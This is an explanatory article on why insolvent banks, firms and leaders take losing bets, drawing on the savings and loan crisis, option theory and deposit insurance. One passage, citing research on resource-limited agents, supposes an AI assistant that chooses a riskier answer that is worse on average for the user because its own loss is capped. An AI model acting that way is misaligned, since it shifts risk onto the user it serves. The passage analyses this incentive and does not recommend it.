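# Gambling for resurrection: why firms, banks and leaders facing ruin or a decisive deadline take extreme risks

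## What does it mean to gamble for resurrection?

Gambling for resurrection means taking a large risk, usually one that loses on average, because only a big win can save an actor who otherwise expects to fail. The phrase is used mainly in the economics of banking, where the gambler is typically a bank that owes more than it owns and puts whatever money it can still raise into long shots. The same reasoning may apply to an ordinary company, a trader hiding a loss or a government losing a war.

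A small, often-repeated example comes from the early years of Federal Express, the American parcel carrier. Every Monday the fuel companies wanted a week's payment in advance, which had reached $24,000, according to Priceonomics. The company had about $5,000 in the bank, and its founder, Frederick Smith, had just failed to get money from the board of General Dynamics. When Roger Frock, who ran operations, returned to Memphis that Monday, he found nearly $32,000 in the account. In Frock's memoir, quoted in Now I Know's *How FedEx Gambled Its Way to Success*, Smith explains that he flew to Las Vegas and won $27,000. That amount fits the change in the bank balance, but the details rest on Frock's memory of one conversation. The winnings paid for about a week of flying, according to El Universo, an Ecuadorian newspaper.

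Smith had little to lose by gambling the company's $5,000, even though casino games lose on average. The money could not pay for the fuel, and a company that sold fast delivery had little future with a grounded fleet. The firm's creditors had the most reason to miss the money if he lost it. Smith himself disliked hearing entrepreneurs described as gamblers, and the Encyclopedia.com entry *Smith, Fred* quotes him as saying that "the most risky path is inaction".

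We know this story because Federal Express survived. If Smith had lost, the company might have been forgotten, and its head of operations would have had much less reason to write a book about it. Stories of founders who gambled in Las Vegas and lost are rarely recorded, so this anecdote is good evidence that such gambles can work, but not of how often they do.

Gambling for resurrection requires three conditions. The actor will probably fail if it carries on as it is. Some available bet, however poor, would rescue it if the bet succeeded. And if the bet fails, most of the extra loss falls on other people, such as lenders, an insurer or the taxpayer. This last condition is easy to overlook in the Las Vegas story because the stake was so small, but it is why economists and regulators worry about the practice. A desperate bank can risk the savings of a whole town, not just its owners' money.

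### Where the phrase comes from

No one seems to have established who first used the phrase. In *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (2019), Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz treat it as a term in general use, and their conference slides date it back "decades" without saying who coined it.

The idea itself was in circulation by the late 1980s, when American savings and loan associations (also called thrifts, lenders that took in savings and made mostly mortgage loans) were failing in large numbers. Much of the early work is by the economist Edward Kane. Kane (1987), in *Dangers of Capital Forbearance*, described an industry split into the living and the living dead, and called the insolvent survivors zombies. Kane (1989), in *How Incentive-Incompatible Deposit-Insurance Funds Fail*, used the terms "endgame gambles" and "go-for-broke gambles" for what is now called gambling for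 resurrection, in this case by thrifts that had already lost their capital.

The savings and loan crisis was also the background to Dewatripont and Tirole's *The Prudential Regulation of Banks* (1993), an influential book on why banks need supervision. When they returned to the subject in 2012, they used the phrase in a passage that Ben-David and colleagues quote. They described a troubled bank that offers higher interest on deposits to attract savers, who count on the state to rescue it if it fails.

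Freixas, Parigi and Rochet (2003) give the tightest definition in *The Lender of Last Resort*. An insolvent bank gambles for resurrection when it borrows to continue a project with a negative expected net present value, meaning that the project's expected returns, discounted for delay, are less than its cost. They also called such gambling typical of banks in distress and listed it among the well-acknowledged facts of the industry. Ben-David and colleagues tested that statement and found that distressed American banks on average reduced their risks. The phrase therefore describes a choice that some actors have a reason to make, but how many of them make it is disputed.

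By 1994, the phrase was also being used outside banking. In an article that year, George Downs and David Rocke applied it to a head of government who keeps fighting a losing war because he would lose office if he made peace.

### A bank in five lines

A small balance sheet is enough to explain most of the vocabulary. The one below shows an imaginary bank, in millions of dollars, before and after some of its borrowers default.

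| | Before the losses | After the losses |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 5 | 5 |
| Loans | 95 | 85 |
| All assets | 100 | 90 |
| Deposits and other debts | 94 | 94 |
| Equity (assets minus debts) | 6 | −4 |

The bank's assets are what it owns, including its loans, which borrowers owe it. Deposits are debts because the bank must repay them. Equity is what the owners would have left if the bank sold its assets and repaid its debts. When the loans lose 10 million in value, equity drops from 6 million to minus 4 million and the bank becomes insolvent.

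Nothing has to happen that day. The bank still has 5 million in cash, which may well cover an ordinary week's withdrawals, so it can stay open. The healthy bank in the left-hand column can have the opposite problem if too many depositors withdraw their money on one morning and it runs out of cash while its loans are still good. Kane (1987), in *No Room for Weak Links in the Chain of Deposit Insurance Reform*, likewise distinguishes between a bank that fails to pay because it is short of cash and one that fails to pay because its assets are worth less than its debts. A central bank is supposed to lend to a sound bank that has run short of cash, but its loans can also keep an insolvent bank going for years. Federal Express was certainly short of cash on its bad weekend. It is much less clear whether it was also insolvent, since a young company with aircraft, customers and interested investors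 may be worth more than it owes and still be unable to buy fuel.

Outsiders often cannot tell an insolvent bank from one that is merely short of cash, and the gamble depends on this. In a model by Freixas and colleagues, a banker learns halfway through an investment that the bank faces heavy withdrawals, that its loans have gone bad, or that all is well. Only the banker knows which. An insolvent bank can therefore pose as one that is short of cash and use the money it borrows to carry on. If supervisors detect the insolvency, they close the bank. If they cannot detect it, they may still be able to give the banker an incentive to declare bankruptcy early. The gambling happens when they do neither and the insolvent or undercapitalised bank keeps operating, which economists call forbearance.

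Ordinary accounting in the 1980s made losses easier to hide because it generally recorded assets at the price the bank had paid for them. Kane points out that a bank could sell assets that had risen in price, book the profit, and keep those that had fallen on the books at their old value. Its reported net worth rose even though its real position had not improved. Home State Savings, an Ohio thrift, was economically insolvent for several years before it closed in March 1985. State examiners had found the source of the trouble, its dealings with a corrupt securities firm, as early as 1980. In the meantime, according to Kane's 1989 paper, the state's insurance fund approved every dividend Home State asked to pay.

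Under limited liability, owners can lose what they put in but need not pay the firm's remaining debts, so someone else must bear the missing 4 million in the right-hand column. The owners in our example have already lost their 6 million, so they are no poorer if the loans lose another 10 million. They are also no richer if the loans recover by 3 million, because equity is still below zero. They gain only if the loans recover by more than 4 million. A cautious plan that reliably earns back 2 million would therefore help the bank's creditors but be worth nothing to its owners.

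Home State's shares kept a fair amount of value while it was insolvent, which Kane attributed to the managers' ability to stop officials from closing the firm. As long as the bank stayed open, its shareholders could still gain if it recovered.

### Why the people who bear the loss do not stop it

Lenders know this, and those with their own money at risk take precautions. Kane notes that private creditors typically insist on terms that let them demand early repayment or take over an insolvent borrower unless the owners quickly put in new capital. These terms prevent the gamble by taking away the money or control the owners would need to make it.

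Deposit insurance weakens this defence. A public fund promises to repay depositors if their bank cannot, which removes their reason to join a panic but also their reason to ask what the bank is doing with their money. In the 1980s, the American federal insurance funds charged a basic premium of one-twelfth of one percent of deposits a year. Kane observed that, for this premium, an insured institution could borrow at close to the interest rate the United States Treasury paid and hold risky assets that would otherwise have cost it far more to finance. Taxpayers bore the rest of the cost, mostly without knowing it.

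Economists call the result moral hazard, the incentive to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. In 1985, six Ohio thrifts had no deposit insurance of any kind. One of them, founded in 1895, required 35 percent equity on its mortgage loans, never lent for longer than fifteen years, and advertised both policies. It gained deposits while state-insured thrifts elsewhere were losing them. Unlike insured savers, its depositors had a reason to care about its lending rules. But one thrift is weak evidence, and its managers may have avoided insurance because they were already cautious.

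An official can gamble too. A regulator who reveals that an insurance fund is bankrupt damages his own career, and one who keeps quiet may be in a better job by the time the hole comes to light. Kane put this choice into a formula. Let *p* be the chance that a cover-up holds until the official has left. A self-interested official conceals the loss as long as

*p* × (value of a clean getaway) + (1 − *p*) × (value of being caught in a collapse) > (value of telling the truth now).

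Kane then supposed, for illustration, that a clean getaway is worth twice as much to the official's career as honesty and three times as much as a collapse. On those numbers, the official keeps hiding the loss until the chance of getting away with it drops below one in four. The formula leaves out the taxpayer's losses, which grow while the official waits. So a supervisor protecting a reputation can want more time, just as an owner with nothing left to lose does. Concern for reputation can therefore encourage a gamble or discourage it, depending on which course puts the reputation at risk and how soon.

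### What the gamble is not

Much reckless-looking behaviour has another explanation, such as sound investment, looting or loss-chasing. A sound investment can be just as risky, as when a drug company puts its last money into a promising trial, but its expected gains exceed its expected losses once everyone's share is counted, and a firm in no trouble would want to make it too. Looting is taking money out of a firm at its creditors' expense, and the looter does not need the firm to recover. *Bank Capital and Risk-Taking*, a 1999 Bank of England working paper, lists looting and "the gamble for resurrection" as separate keywords. Loss-chasing is raising one's bets after a loss to get back to even, which people do with their own money and without facing ruin.

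Fraud and gambling for resurrection can occur in the same firm. Kane recounts that insiders at several large Maryland thrifts destroyed the thrifts' net worth through fraudulent self-enrichment, and that the same thrifts then offered high deposit rates and lent the proceeds to speculative property projects. After a collapse, theft, failed gambles and honest mistakes all appear on the balance sheet as lost net worth. Telling them apart requires knowing what the people in charge believed at the time and what they stood to gain if the firm survived.

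### Collapse and the decisive deadline

A decisive deadline may create a temptation similar to the one an actor feels when approaching collapse. The deadline could be an election, a final battle, or a race in which the winner takes nearly the whole prize. A laggard, meaning a contestant who is behind and expects to lose unless something unusual happens, gains little from a steady plan that ends in second place, while a long shot offers at least some chance of winning.

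The two situations may not be alike. The owners of an insolvent bank have already lost their stake, but a laggard may still be solvent. If it loses the race, it keeps its staff, customers and reputation, all of which it could lose in a reckless bet. Its position resembles the insolvent bank's only to the extent that second place is worthless. The losses also fall on different people. A bank's gamble mostly hurts its lenders and guarantors, who could in principle have written protections into their contracts, while a laggard that cuts corners on safety may harm strangers who never had a contract with it. Finally, a competent examiner with access to the loan files can estimate whether a bank is insolvent, but the claim that a contest is decisive, with no second chance, is a forecast, often made by the people who want to take the risk.

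## Why can a losing bet be the best choice for someone close to ruin?

The owners of an insolvent firm have already lost their stake, so they can prefer a bet that makes the firm poorer on average. Suppose a firm has assets worth 90 and owes 100, due in a year. If it plays safe, its assets will still be worth 90, the creditors will take all of it, and the owners will get nothing. If it gambles, it has a one-in-five chance of ending up with 140 and otherwise ends up with 60.

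| | Play safe | Gamble wins (probability 0.2) | Gamble loses (probability 0.8) | Average of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 90 | 140 | 60 | 76 |
| Creditors get | 90 | 100 | 60 | 68 |
| Owners get | 0 | 40 | 0 | 8 |

The gamble costs the creditors 22 on average. The owners gain 8 of that, and the other 14 is lost. Owners who care only about their own money will take the gamble anyway.

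The owners would take much worse bets too. Suppose the firm had a one in a hundred chance of reaching 140 and otherwise ended up with nothing. Its assets would average 1.4 and the owners would average 0.4, which is still more than nothing. As long as the safe course is certain to leave the owners with nothing, they are better off taking any bet that has some chance of paying them, however low its average return.

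The same gamble, which either adds 50 to the firm's assets or takes away 30, is less attractive to owners with more to lose. A firm that began with assets of 130 would end up with 180 or 100, so its creditors would get their 100 in either case and the owners would bear the whole average loss, keeping 16 instead of 30. But if the firm began with 110, the owners would average 12 with the gamble and 10 without it. The break-even point is 112.5, so the owners of a distressed firm can prefer a losing bet while the firm is still solvent. If the firm had less than 50, this gamble couldn't help the owners, because even a win would leave the firm unable to pay its debts.

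### Equity as an option

If A is the value of the firm's assets when the debts fall due, and D is what it owes, the owners receive

max(A − D, 0),

meaning A − D or zero, whichever is larger. This is also the payoff of a call option, the right to buy something at a fixed price, which the holder uses only if the thing turns out to be worth more than that price. Black and Scholes (1973), in *Options and Liabilities*, made the connection with an imaginary company that owns nothing but shares in another company and has to repay its bonds in ten years. In effect, the bondholders own the assets, and the shareholders have the right to buy them back by paying off the debt. If the assets are worth less than the debt after ten years, the shareholders let the bondholders keep them.

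An option is worth more when the price of the underlying asset is more volatile, because the holder gains from every rise above the fixed price but loses nothing more as the price falls further below it. In the next table, the firm again starts with 90 and owes 100, but it now bets on a fair coin toss, so the average value of its assets stays at 90.

| Size of the bet | Assets after a win or a loss | Owners' average | Creditors' average |
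|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 or 85 | 0 | 90 |
| 20 | 110 or 70 | 5 | 85 |
| 40 | 130 or 50 | 15 | 75 |
| 80 | 170 or 10 | 35 | 55 |

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, described how an owner could exploit this. He promises lenders a safe investment, sells them bonds at the price a safe investment would justify, and then switches to a riskier investment with the same average return. His shares gain exactly what the bonds lose. For the link between volatility and the value of shares, they relied on papers that Robert Merton published in 1973 and 1974. They also cited Dan Galai and Ronald Masulis, who in 1976 applied option pricing to mergers and corporate investment. Jensen and Meckling then considered a riskier investment that is also worse on average. In that case,

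owners' gain = creditors' loss − value destroyed,

or 8 = 22 − 14 in our first example. A bad investment can therefore benefit the owners whenever the creditors lose more than the firm as a whole does.

Jensen and Meckling warned that the option-pricing formulas are not strictly correct here, because they assume that the firm's total value does not depend on how much it owes. That assumption fails when debt tempts owners into bad investments. The arithmetic in the tables avoids this problem because it uses only the payoffs.

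### Deposit insurance as the matching option

Suppose the firm is a bank and its 100 of debt is all insured deposits. If the bank plays safe, the insurer covers a shortfall of 10. If it gambles, the insurer pays nothing after a win and 40 after a loss, or 32 on average. The gamble therefore costs the insurer an extra 22, the same amount the creditors lost in the first example. Depositors get their 100 either way, so they have no reason to object.

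The insurer has in effect given the bank a put option, which is the right to sell something at a fixed price. The San Francisco Fed's *The 1997 Nobel Prize in Economics* (1998) describes the arrangement in these terms: a bank whose assets fall below the value of its deposits fails and hands the assets to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the American insurer, which covers the deposits. At the moment of repayment, the owners' call and the insurer's put always satisfy

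max(A − D, 0) − max(D − A, 0) = A − D.

In our example, the firm owes 100. If it plays safe, its assets are worth 90, so the owners get nothing and the creditors lose 10. If it gambles, its assets are worth 76 on average, with the owners getting 8 and the creditors losing 32 on average. Gambling therefore leaves the owners 8 better off on average, even though it leaves the creditors 22 worse off and reduces the firm's expected value by 14.

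Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, used this equivalence to price the guarantee. The calculation uses the value and volatility of the insured assets, among other things, as the Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance* explains. A fair premium would therefore rise when a bank takes more risk. The basic American premium of the 1980s did not rise with risk, so a bank could make its insurance more valuable without paying more for it.

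The guarantee would cost very little if officials could watch a bank continuously and close it as soon as its assets fell to the value of its deposits. *Pricing Deposit Insurance in the UK* discusses a model in which regulators delay liquidation and a bank is likely to have a large negative net worth by the time it closes. Forbearance makes the put option more valuable to the owners because the assets have more time to change in value, and the insurer covers any further fall.

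### Why the bet has to be large

In the coin-toss table, a bet of 5 is useless to the owners because it cannot bring the assets above 95. A series of these bets could help them, since three wins in a row would bring the assets to 105, but that amounts to a larger bet spread over time. Betting helps the owners only if the total winnings can exceed the shortfall before the debts fall due.

A small losing bet becomes unattractive to the owners once the firm has some chance of recovering without it. Suppose the firm owes 100 and its assets will turn out to be worth 90 or 130 with equal probability, so the owners get 15 on average if they do nothing. A coin toss that wins 4 or loses 6 makes no difference to the owners if the assets are worth 90, and costs them 1 on average if the assets are worth 130. It lowers their overall average to 14.5, so they refuse. If the bet is ten times larger, winning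 40 or losing 60, their average rises to 25 and they accept, even though the firm now loses 10 on average instead of 1.

*Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) proves that a risk-averse person with limited liability will refuse any bet that loses on average if it is shrunk below a certain size, provided their other wealth is uncertain and has some chance of ending up above the liability limit. The expected loss shrinks in proportion to the bet, but the benefit of limited liability shrinks faster. That benefit arises only if the person's other wealth is close enough to the limit for the bet to carry it across, which becomes less likely as the bet gets smaller.

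The theorem does not cover someone who is certain to end up below the limit. Mu and colleagues point out that such a person has no reason to refuse any gamble. The owners in the first example are in this position. Most distressed firms have some chance of recovery, so their owners should avoid small losing bets. A firm may therefore be consistent in haggling over small bills while staking everything on one doubtful project.

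### Other fallbacks

Bankruptcy is one of many fallbacks that limit what a person can lose. Managers can leave a failed firm for another job, and people who build houses in the path of hurricanes may expect disaster relief. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Outside options and risk attitude*, studied the general case, in which a person chooses a risky prospect, sees the result and may then take the fallback instead. They proved that gaining a fallback always makes a person's choices less risk-averse. For example, a cautious person might prefer a guaranteed 40 to a coin toss that pays 100 or nothing. With a fallback worth 36, the toss yields either 100 or 36, while the guaranteed 40 is no better than before, and most people would now take the toss.

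This half of the theorem formalises an old idea. Curello and colleagues quote Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that people would invest as shareholders, who could lose only their own share, in ventures where they would never risk their whole fortune as partners. The less familiar half is that, under fairly mild mathematical conditions, any decrease in risk aversion could be the result of a new fallback. If a banker starts making bigger bets, we cannot tell from his choices alone whether he has become bolder or has found a way to make someone else bear the losses. An investigator needs other evidence, such as the bank's true balance sheet or the terms of the banker's contract.

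### What happens after a loss

Suppose the firm in the first example gambles and loses. It now has 60 and must gain more than 40 before its owners get anything, up from just over 10 before the loss. If it can repeat the original gamble, which adds 50 or takes away 30, the owners' average payoff is 2 instead of 8. After a second loss, the firm has 30, and winning the same gamble would bring it only to 80. The owners now need a bet that can win more than 70. Interest makes this worse by increasing the debts while the assets shrink.

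A manager who mainly wants to keep the firm open could raise the stakes after each loss. Suppose the firm has 90 and he can bet on fair coin tosses. He first bets 12, which brings the firm to 102 if he wins and 78 if he loses. After a loss he bets 24, and after a second loss he bets 48, so a win at any stage brings the firm to 102. This plan has a seven in eight chance of rescuing the firm. If all three bets lose, the creditors are left with 6 instead of 90. Anyone who saw only the successes would probably think the manager was good at recovering from setbacks.

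Owners who want as much money as possible would prefer a single toss for 80, which gives them an average of 35. The doubling strategy gives them an average of only 1.75, because a successful rescue leaves them with 2. So "gambling for resurrection" can mean one enormous bet or a series of growing ones, depending on whether the person in charge cares more about profit or survival.

A long record of success can be even more misleading when a firm is solvent and borrows heavily. Kuszmaul (2026), in *With Leverage, the Gambler is Not the One Who Gets Ruined*, starts from the classic problem of the gambler's ruin. A gambler who makes only fair bets with his own money has at most a one-in-*r* chance of multiplying it by *r* before he goes broke. Kuszmaul then allows the gambler to risk *L* times his own money on each bet by borrowing the rest. The best possible chance of success rises to about

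*r*^(−1/*L*).

With tenfold leverage, the gambler can multiply his money by a thousand about half the time. He does this by making bets that almost always win a little but occasionally lose everything, including the borrowed money. Each win lets him borrow more for the next bet. If he tried to win the whole amount with one big bet, he would succeed only about 1 percent of the time.

Kuszmaul applies this to Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that failed in 2008. Lehman's equity grew roughly eightfold from 1995, and its assets were more than twenty times its equity throughout. In the model, a firm with twentyfold leverage would grow this much about 90 percent of the time even if its bets were merely fair. When Lehman went bankrupt, it was worth about minus $150 billion. Kuszmaul presents this as a toy model and notes that some of Lehman's growth may have come from new capital. The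 calculation is still a good reason not to treat a leveraged firm's past profits as proof that its bets are sound. It does not apply directly to an insolvent firm, which has no equity to multiply.

### How the time remaining changes the choice

Someone who expects many more profitable years has a reason to be careful, which the one-year example leaves out, because ruin would end those profits too. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) modelled this with AI agents in mind in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*. Their agent has a budget that rises or falls with each action, and it must stop permanently if the budget reaches zero. The agent can never lose more than its budget, which encourages risk, but the prospect of losing everything it could have earned later makes it more cautious.

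The agent's choice depends on its budget and the number of rounds left. When the budget is small, the agent ignores how bad the bad outcomes are if little time remains, but tends to choose whatever keeps its budget from running out if many rounds remain. With a large enough budget, it picks the action with the highest average reward.

One example is an AI assistant whose user will leave if satisfaction falls to zero. A moderate answer gains 10 points 90 percent of the time and otherwise loses 20, for an average gain of 7. An extreme answer gains 10 points 95 percent of the time and otherwise loses 100, for an average gain of 4.5. Suppose satisfaction stands at 10 and only one answer remains. The assistant can lose no more than 10 points, so for it the moderate answer gains 8 on average and the extreme answer gains 9. It chooses the extreme answer, although a person who bore the full loss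 would choose the moderate one.

Raising the penalty for the worst outcome from 100 to 1,000 would change nothing, because the assistant would still lose only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the designer has to reward actions that cannot lead to that outcome. By the same logic, a larger fine will probably do little to deter the owners of a firm that cannot pay the existing one.

The agent in the model has to stop at zero, while an insolvent bank under forbearance can keep operating far below zero. The caution the model predicts therefore applies most clearly to actors who still have something to lose, including franchise value (the future profits that depend on survival). The recklessness it predicts near the end may also apply to actors who face a deadline for reasons other than debt.

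### Why creditors do not always prevent it

Lenders can foresee the gamble. Suppose the owners sell their debt just before choosing between the safe plan and the gamble. Lenders will pay 90 if they trust the owners to play safe, but only 68 if they expect the gamble. With shares worth 8, the owners then have 76, instead of the 90 they could have had by making a believable promise to play safe. Jensen and Meckling concluded that the owners bear the cost of the gamble if lenders correctly anticipate it. But according to *On Defining the Agency Costs of Debt*, Barnea, Haugen and Senbet argued in 1981 that bondholders bear the cost, and Roberts and Viscione argued in 1984 that owners and bondholders share it.

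Owners who expect to bear the cost of their own temptation to take risks have a reason to accept covenants, which are loan terms that restrict what the borrower can do. Covenants commonly limit dividends and further borrowing. In an extreme case described by Black and Scholes, a company without such limits could sell everything it owns, pay the proceeds to its shareholders and leave its bonds worthless. Excessive risk is harder to forbid than a dividend, because almost any business decision can change how risky a firm is. Jensen and Meckling thought that complete protection would require terms so detailed that the lenders would practically have to manage the firm.

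Lenders can also make short loans, which give them frequent chances to take their money back. They then need to notice trouble before the next renewal rather than predict every risky decision. This is difficult because an insolvent bank can look like one that is only short of cash. Frightened lenders may also withdraw from a sound firm.

Lenders can make a gamble more likely by charging more. Take a firm with assets of 115 and debts of 100, whose owners can take a gamble that adds 50 with probability 0.2 and otherwise loses 30. They will refuse, because the gamble is worth 13 to them and the safe course is worth 15. If lenders who fear the gamble raise the amount due to 110, the safe course is worth only 5 to the owners and the gamble is worth 11, so they will now take it.

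All these defences work best when lenders set their terms shortly before the risky decision and will bear the loss themselves. They are much weaker for someone who bought a ten-year bond when the firm was healthy and cannot change its terms now that the firm is in trouble. They are absent when lenders expect deposit insurance or a rescue to cover their losses.

Debt can also make owners too cautious. Suppose the owners of our original firm could spend 2 of their own money to raise its assets from 90 to 98. They would refuse, because the creditors would collect the entire gain. Jensen and Meckling credit Stewart Myers with showing in 1975 that indebted firms may pass up good investments for this reason. The interests of owners and creditors may therefore still conflict when a distressed firm cuts back its investments.

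Eugene Fama and Merton Miller published a numerical example of the conflict between shareholders and bondholders in 1972, but they considered it probably unimportant in practice because an investment that is worth more than it costs generally helps both groups. Jensen and Meckling replied that shareholders can also benefit from projects that reduce the firm's total value, and that how much the conflict matters is an empirical question.

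## Did insolvent savings and loans gamble in the 1980s?

Some insolvent savings and loans did gamble with depositors' money in the 1980s, and depositors had no reason to withhold it because it was insured. But the owners of the most notorious institutions often seem not to have cared whether their bets paid off, which looks more like looting than gambling. Falling oil and property prices also ruined many lenders that were neither looted nor desperate.

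### How the thrifts became insolvent

In 1980, about 4,000 federally insured thrifts held $604 billion of assets, mostly home mortgages. They lent savers' deposits for decades at fixed rates, but savers could demand higher interest or withdraw their money. When market interest rates rose sharply, thrifts had to pay savers more, while the income from their existing mortgages did not rise. A $100,000 mortgage paying 8 percent might then sell for only $80,000, but the thrift still owed its depositors the full $100,000. The industry lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982, according to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*.

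At the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with $220 billion of assets were insolvent. Fixed-rate home loans had made them insolvent. Even if those loans count as a gamble, federal policy encouraged thrifts to make home loans. A national commission later estimated that closing all the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), which insured their deposits, had $6.3 billion.

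### Forbearance

The government could have found the rest of the money, but the Reagan administration firmly opposed spending cash on the thrifts and did not want to alarm the public by closing hundreds of them. Many officials also thought the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. Roger Mehle, a senior Treasury official, argued that thrifts had no serious problem because they received their mortgage income in cash but merely credited most of their interest costs to savers' accounts. This showed that the thrifts had cash, but a lender can have cash and still be insolvent.

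Waiting was not a foolish policy in 1982. Interest rates did fall sharply, and many traditional thrifts made profits again in 1983. Garcia (1988), in *The FSLIC Is "Broke" in More Ways Than One*, followed the 222 thrifts that were insolvent under ordinary accounting at the end of 1982. Ordinary accounting includes intangible assets, so it counts fewer thrifts as insolvent than measures that exclude them. Four years later, 145 of the 222 were still open, of which 80 were still insolvent and 65 had recovered, at least on paper.

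For the 80, waiting was expensive. Garcia points out that an insolvent thrift cannot make a profit just by earning slightly more on its assets than it pays on its deposits, because it has fewer assets than deposits. It needs

(return on assets) ÷ (interest paid on debts) > debts ÷ assets.

A thrift with assets of 90 and debts of 100 that pays 9 percent on its deposits must earn more than 10 percent on its assets to break even. If safe loans pay 9.5 percent, a manager who makes only safe loans will see the thrift's shortfall grow a little every year. He can hope for lower interest rates, or he can look for loans that pay 12 or 15 percent but are more likely to default.

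The thrifts' regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, kept them legally open by changing the definition of capital. It cut the required net worth from 5 percent of insured deposits to 4 percent in 1980 and 3 percent in 1982. New thrifts had twenty years to reach that level, so founders could put in $2 million and have a thrift with $1.3 billion of assets by the end of its first year. A thrift that sold a mortgage at a loss because rates had risen could spread the loss over ten years and count the unrecognised part as an asset.

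The rules for goodwill were even odder, because they let a thrift report profits from a takeover that made it poorer. Goodwill is the amount by which the price of a company exceeds the value of its identifiable assets minus its debts, and a buyer normally pays it for something real, such as loyal customers. Akerlof and Romer (1993), in *Looting*, show what happened when a thrift bought an insolvent competitor. Suppose the competitor has mortgages with a face value of $4 billion, now worth $3 billion, and owes depositors $3.8 billion. The buyer pays nothing for it but becomes $800 million poorer by taking on its debts, and records that $800 million as goodwill. Most of the mortgages will be repaid in full within about seven years, so the buyer counts a seventh of the $1 billion discount, or $143 million, as income each year. It writes off the goodwill over forty years, at $20 million a year.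 The takeover's real cost is $80 million a year in lost income. After both deductions, the buyer has an extra $43 million a year to report as profit and pay out in dividends for seven years.

The industry's goodwill rose from $7.9 billion in June 1982 to $22 billion at the end of 1983, when it made up two thirds of regulatory capital. This limited the Bank Board's power to intervene, because it could not act until a thrift was insolvent under these lenient rules. Kane thought Congress and federal regulators were managing the FSLIC much as officials in Ohio and Maryland had managed the state funds that collapsed in 1985.

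### New powers and new owners

Congress meanwhile gave thrifts more ways to raise and lend money. In 1980, it increased deposit insurance from $40,000 to $100,000 per account and gave thrifts broader authority to lend for land purchases and construction. In 1982, it removed the limit on how much they could lend relative to a property's value, so a thrift could finance an entire project. The 1980 and 1982 laws also ended the ceilings on deposit interest. California, Florida and Texas gave their state-chartered thrifts even broader powers.

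Supervision did not keep up. The average Bank Board examiner earned $24,775 in 1984, while average pay at the three federal agencies that supervised commercial banks ranged from $30,764 to $37,900. Thrifts often hired away the Board's experienced examiners. Until 1987, examiners could not make a thrift set money aside promptly for loans that were going bad.

The FDIC figures show how the industry grew after the losses of the early 1980s:

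| End of year | Industry assets ($ billion) | Net income for the year ($ billion) | Insolvent thrifts | Their assets ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 604 | 0.8 | 43 | 0.4 |
| 1982 | 686 | −4.1 | 415 | 220 |
| 1983 | 814 | 1.9 | 515 | 285 |
| 1985 | 1,068 | 3.7 | 705 | 358 |
| 1987 | 1,249 | −7.8 | 672 | 354 |
| 1989 | 1,252 | −17.6 | 516 | 291 |

Total assets at savings and loans rose 56 percent between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, more than twice the rate at commercial and savings banks. Mortgage loans fell from 78 percent of their assets in 1981 to 56 percent in 1986. Reformers wanted some of this shift, because a lender that holds only fixed-rate mortgages is badly exposed to changes in interest rates. Savings and loans also put money into casinos, ski resorts and windmill farms, but the FDIC thinks loans to property developers were probably the main cause of failure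 after 1982.

Many of the people making these loans had not inherited any losses, so they were not gambling for resurrection. Regulators chartered 492 new thrifts between 1980 and 1986, and from 1982 one person could own a whole thrift, which had previously needed at least 400 shareholders. The buyers included dentists as well as property developers, who could then lend to their own industry. These newcomers had so little of their own money at stake that their incentives were nearly the same as an insolvent owner's.

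### Empire Savings

Empire Savings and Loan, in Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13 million of assets in 1981 to more than $300 million in 1983. To attract deposits, Empire and other Texas thrifts offered about one percentage point more than commercial banks on certificates of deposit, and brokers moved savings in bulk to the thrifts with the best rates. When Empire failed, large certificates made up more than 90 percent of its debts.

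Akerlof and Romer recount that a group of developers and thrift owners sold parcels of land back and forth to one another at rising prices, and a friendly appraiser used those prices to value similar parcels. Empire could then lend a developer more than his land was worth while recording ample collateral in its files.

Borrowers needed little money of their own to get these loans. In a typical construction loan, a developer might ask for $1 million for two years, at 12 percent interest and with a 4 percent fee. The thrift would add the $240,000 of interest and the $40,000 fee to the loan, making it $1.28 million, and use the added money to pay itself the interest and fee. The developer had no payments to make for two years, so he could not miss one. The thrift reported the interest as income, and regulatory rules also let it report much of the fee at once. Often the developer had given no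 personal guarantee and could walk away when the loan came due.

A thrift that lends this way looks most profitable when it is growing fastest, because the fees from new loans hide the losses building up in the old ones. Among the fastest-growing thrifts, fees accounted for nearly all net income in 1983 and 1984. Growth also required new borrowers, because the rules capped how much a thrift could lend to each one. Empire eventually paid a finder's fee to anyone who brought in a new "developer", who needed little more than a financial statement clean enough to satisfy the examiners.

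Empire failed in March 1984. The Bank Board then barred thrifts with too little capital from growing by more than the interest they credited to existing deposits, and the whole industry's growth dropped from nearly 20 percent in 1984 to under 10 percent in 1985.

### Gambling or looting?

Akerlof and Romer argue that Empire's owners and others like them were looting. If a thrift is really worth more to its owners than the most they can take out before it fails, after allowing for the risk of prosecution, they do best by running it well. If they can take out more than it is worth, they take out as much as they can and let it default.

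Suppose a thrift has $3 million of its owners' money and $97 million of deposits, on which it pays 10 percent. It lends the whole $100 million to an office developer at 14 percent and includes the first year's interest in the loan, so $86 million goes into the project and the thrift keeps $14 million as interest. At the end of the year, the thrift pays its depositors $9.7 million and its owners the remaining $4.3 million. Its books still show a $100 million loan, $97 million of deposits and $3 million of net worth, enough to meet a 3 percent requirement. Then the developer defaults, and the building turns out to be worth $60 million.

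The owners put in $3 million and took out $4.3 million. If they had honestly earned 10 percent, they would have had $3.3 million, so M exceeded V by $1 million. The insurer lost $37 million. The scheme worked because the thrift reported a return 4 percentage points above its cost of funds and had capital of only 3 percent. With capital of 10 percent, the owners would have had to keep up the pretence for about three years to get their money back.

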